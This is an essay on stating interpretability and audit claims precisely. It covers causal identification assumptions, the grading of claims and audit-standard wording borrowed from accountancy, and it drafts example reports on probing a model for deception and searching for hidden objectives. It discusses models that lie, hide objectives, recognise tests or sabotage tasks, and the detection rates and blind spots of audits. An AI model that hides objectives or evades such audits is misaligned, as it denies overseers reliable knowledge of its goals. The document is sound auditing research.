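A causal claim needs more than a list of decompositions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions under which their data would support the claim. Economists already do this. For example, a study of whether a training course raises wages may have to assume that people who took the course did not differ from those who didn't in unmeasured ways such as ambition. When the study states that assumption, readers can dispute it.

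Lin and Liu propose five requirements for interpretability papers:

- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
- If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
- Number the assumptions in a section of their own, with reasons and evidence for each.
- For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of what would count against it.
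- Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu's example is the 2023 paper on how GPT-2 names the recipient in sentences like the one about the mango. The paper copied activations between runs and measured how much the model's preference for the right name changed. Its conclusion that it had found the mechanism depended on three assumptions: the circuit contained every route to the answer, copying did not activate a dormant parallel route, and the preference score captured the behaviour. A large change in the score does not test the first two, because the effect might travel along another route. Presenting such a score as causal support without stating the assumptions is what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution.

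The audit covered ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the claim, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation score in place of the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

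One person chose and coded the ten papers, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. A larger check on 30 papers adds little, because its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and were unlikely to find a section on assumptions there. Their count of papers with substitution ranges from 19 to 26, depending on how disagreements are resolved. But the argument does not depend on the counts, since a causal conclusion needs these assumptions however many authors omit them.

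Lin and Liu expect critics to say such sections would become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from empty ones. An auditor can guard against boilerplate by naming the result that would make her withdraw the claim. The proposal is less useful for clearances. Lin and Liu warn that switching off a component may have no effect because the concept is spread over many other components, but a list of assumptions does not show how often a search misses its target.

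### Grading a claim by what it depends on

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn a kind of abstract multiplication. A third paper later showed that both were partly right. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of specific results. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions it depends on, down to a single plot. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would downgrade the claim and alert the people following it. A clearance could link to the test models the auditor used to measure her sensitivity, so that readers would learn of any flaw found in those models.

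They also sketch how software could grade a claim from A to E. Their example is the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary connections. The system would use probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Some values would come from measurements, such as how much performance drops when researchers remove a connection. The system would infer the values of other statements, including that a connection is critical and that the whole circuit is minimal. The grade would depend on how the minimality value compares with thresholds such as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60.

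The inference uses weighted rules. An invented example is "if the circuit is sufficient for the task and removing connection E hurts performance, then E is critical." If A and B have the values a and b, then "A and B" has the value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. So if sufficiency has the value 1 and the performance drop has the value 0.8, the rule's condition has the value 0.8. Setting "E is critical" to 0.5 would then violate the rule by 0.3. The system chooses the unknown values that minimize the weighted total of these violations.

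A grade like this shows that small doubts add up. If a claim needs five assumptions, each with the value 0.9, their conjunction has the value 0.5. But the formula doesn't account for whether the assumptions are related. Suppose Fine's blob is also a borderline case of "small", and that "pink", "red" and "small" each have the value 0.5. "Pink and red" must be false, while "pink and small" could be true, yet any formula that uses only the two values has to give both conjunctions the same value. Such a formula also can't distinguish two probes that share an error from two that fail for different reasons. To do that, the system would need additional rules about which methods fail together.

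A single letter grade also hides which part of the evidence is weak. Lan and colleagues describe an invented medical study that claims to have found the components a model uses to flag heart attacks as urgent. The auditors approve almost everything but find that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". That probability could rise from 0.2 to 0.3 while the probability of "not urgent" rose just as much, and then the components would not have affected the choice between the two answers. This fault alone invalidates the conclusion, but a good average grade would hide it.

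Their ten-item scorecard is more informative. A language model checks whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for each item. In their example, the explanation passes eight items and fails two, because the analysis did not include several random seeds or alternative ways to break ties when removing connections. The model checks only what is written, not whether it is true. Lan and colleagues say people should treat such scores as suggestions, and the individual items are more useful to a reader than the total.

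### The accountants' form of words

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is a standard for checking information other than past financial accounts. Under it, a practitioner can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of missing a serious misstatement to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to her attention that made her believe the information was seriously wrong. A guide by Ciferi gives the usual wording as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe", followed by the possible misstatement.

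"No hidden objective found" has the same negative form. The accountants' version is legitimate because the standard behind it requires criteria, meaning benchmarks for judging the information, and is written for practitioners who follow a code of ethics and work in firms with quality control. A model report from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, also bases the conclusion on the procedures performed and the evidence obtained. Regulators also give the form authority, as when the FRC's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020) adopted the IAASB's text for the United Kingdom.

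The audit of Claude Mythos Preview lacked much of this support. Anthropic was auditing its own model, and the model's card gives no agreed benchmark for when a model counts as having a hidden objective and no estimate of how often the methods miss one. Financial auditors also probably get better feedback, because a serious misstatement often comes to light when a company runs out of money. An auditor who uses the phrase without this support invites more trust than her methods justify.

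The IAASB also requires limited assurance to be meaningful, meaning it must raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The searches by agents with natural language autoencoders would probably fail this test, since finding nothing only lowers a 10% probability to 8.6%.

When a practitioner cannot get the assurance she planned, the standard lets her give a qualified conclusion. If that would not be enough for readers, she must either withdraw or decline to give a conclusion. An auditor whose tools cannot read the relevant layers should be equally willing to write "we cannot give a conclusion on hidden objectives".

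One report can also offer both reasonable and limited assurance, as a combined example in the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) does. An outside auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer ran the searches it describes and found nothing, because the auditor can check this against the records, but only limited assurance that the model has no hidden objective.

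### Three claims rewritten

The model wordings below use invented figures. The first replaces "this model represents deception" when the panel is split.

> Our panel did not settle whether model M represents deception. We say M represents deception if its activations carry information about whether its own statement is a lie, beyond information about its assigned role. We tested one layer during a game in which M had a secret role and always lied about it. A linear probe flagged the lies, but the deception features of dictionary D stayed inactive and the output of verbalizer V did not mention deception. Our rule, set in advance, required two of the three methods to detect deception for a finding. In 20 test models that we trained to lie, the probe detected deception in 16, the dictionary in 8 and the verbalizer in 10. In 20 honest models with secret roles, they gave 5, 1 and 1 false alarms,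 respectively. The result covers only this game, and we did not test whether M uses the information. If the probe also flags honest statements that M makes in the same role, we will discard the probe's result. If it reliably distinguishes those statements from lies, we will report a finding.

With these figures, a reader can check that "did not settle" is fair. If the methods err independently, this set of verdicts is

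(0.8 / 0.25) × (0.6 / 0.95) × (0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 1.06

times as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent. Whatever probability she started with should hardly change.

The second wording is for a panel that agrees, followed by a causal test.

> Model M represents deception in the secret-role game, meaning that its activations carry information about whether its own statement is a lie and that M uses this information when it answers. The probe, dictionary D and verbalizer V all detected it at one layer. We chose the dictionary feature and trained the probe on different examples. When we removed the probe's direction from M's activations, M lied in 35% of 200 games instead of 90%. When we removed random directions, it lied in 88%. Replacing M's activity along the probe's direction with its value from an honest game also reduced lying, but using a value from another dishonest game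 did not. We assume that we did not simply damage M's ability to play, and its share of legal moves stayed at 99%. The whole procedure gave a finding in 12 of 20 models trained to lie and in none of 20 honest models with secret roles. The claim does not cover other tasks or M's intentions. We would withdraw it if a probe trained on new games failed to reproduce the effect.

The wording includes the number of honest models because 20 is a small sample. With no false alarms among 20, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. With that rate and a sensitivity of 60%, a prior probability of 50% would rise to 81%, but a prior of 5% would rise only to about 18%. Since M visibly lies in this game, a reader has good reason to start well above 5%.

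The third wording replaces "no hidden objective found".

> We searched model M for a hidden objective, meaning a goal that M pursues across tasks and does not disclose when asked, and found none. We used chat, prompts written by a helper model, an activation oracle and dictionary D, each with its own budget. We would have reported a finding if a human auditor had confirmed a lead from any of them. We ran the same search on 40 models with different planted objectives. It found 17 of the 20 planted with documents and 13 of the 20 planted by training a model to imitate another. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 20 harmless models. At the lower detection rate, 65%, our result reduces a prior 10% chance that M has a hidden objective to about 4%. We tested the release version in English and without tools. The result does not cover later training or conditions that we did not try. A confirmed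 lead from any method would overturn it. Evidence that M recognised our tests, or that natural objectives are harder to find than planted ones, would weaken it.

The 4% is uncertain. For 13 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 41% to 85%, which puts the remaining probability between about 2% and 7%. A reader with a different prior can redo the calculation from these numbers, but not from "no hidden objective found".

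### Are such statements too long?

Each of these wordings is well over a hundred words long, but a minister or board member may read only one line. Accountants can use the short phrase "limited assurance" because a published standard defines it. Until model auditors have equally well-defined phrases, they need a headline that makes sense alone, with the full statement beneath it.

The headline for the first claim could be "Methods disagree on whether the model represents deception", and for the third, "No hidden objective found by a search that detects about 65% of planted ones". A headline loses most of the scope, so it should never be stronger than the statement beneath it. Writers easily get this wrong. For example, the summary of Anthropic's June card described a model's awareness of wrongdoing more firmly than the earlier card had. If a clearance has room for only one number, it should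 be the sensitivity, because readers are likely to assume that the search would have found whatever was there.

### Does naming the decomposition make a claim arbitrary?

A claim that holds only "under dictionary D" can be relative without being arbitrary, although critics could also object that if every claim is worded this way, an auditor can choose a dictionary that gives the answer she wants. According to the Stanford entry, whether something is heavy depends on the gravitational field. A person with a mass of 80 kilograms weighs about 785 newtons on Earth and 130 on the Moon. Once the place is fixed, nobody can choose the answer, and physicists can calculate one weight from the other.

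The objection has some force, because auditors have no such formula for converting one dictionary's verdict into another's. Measured error rates partly substitute for one, because they connect a verdict under D to a fact about the model. If the auditor declares the panel and its admission tests in advance, or someone else sets them, the auditor can't choose D after seeing the answer.

Some safety claims don't depend on a decomposition. If an auditor has a transcript in which the model sabotages a task, she can report the sabotage without naming a dictionary. She needs a dictionary only to make a claim about what happened inside the model.
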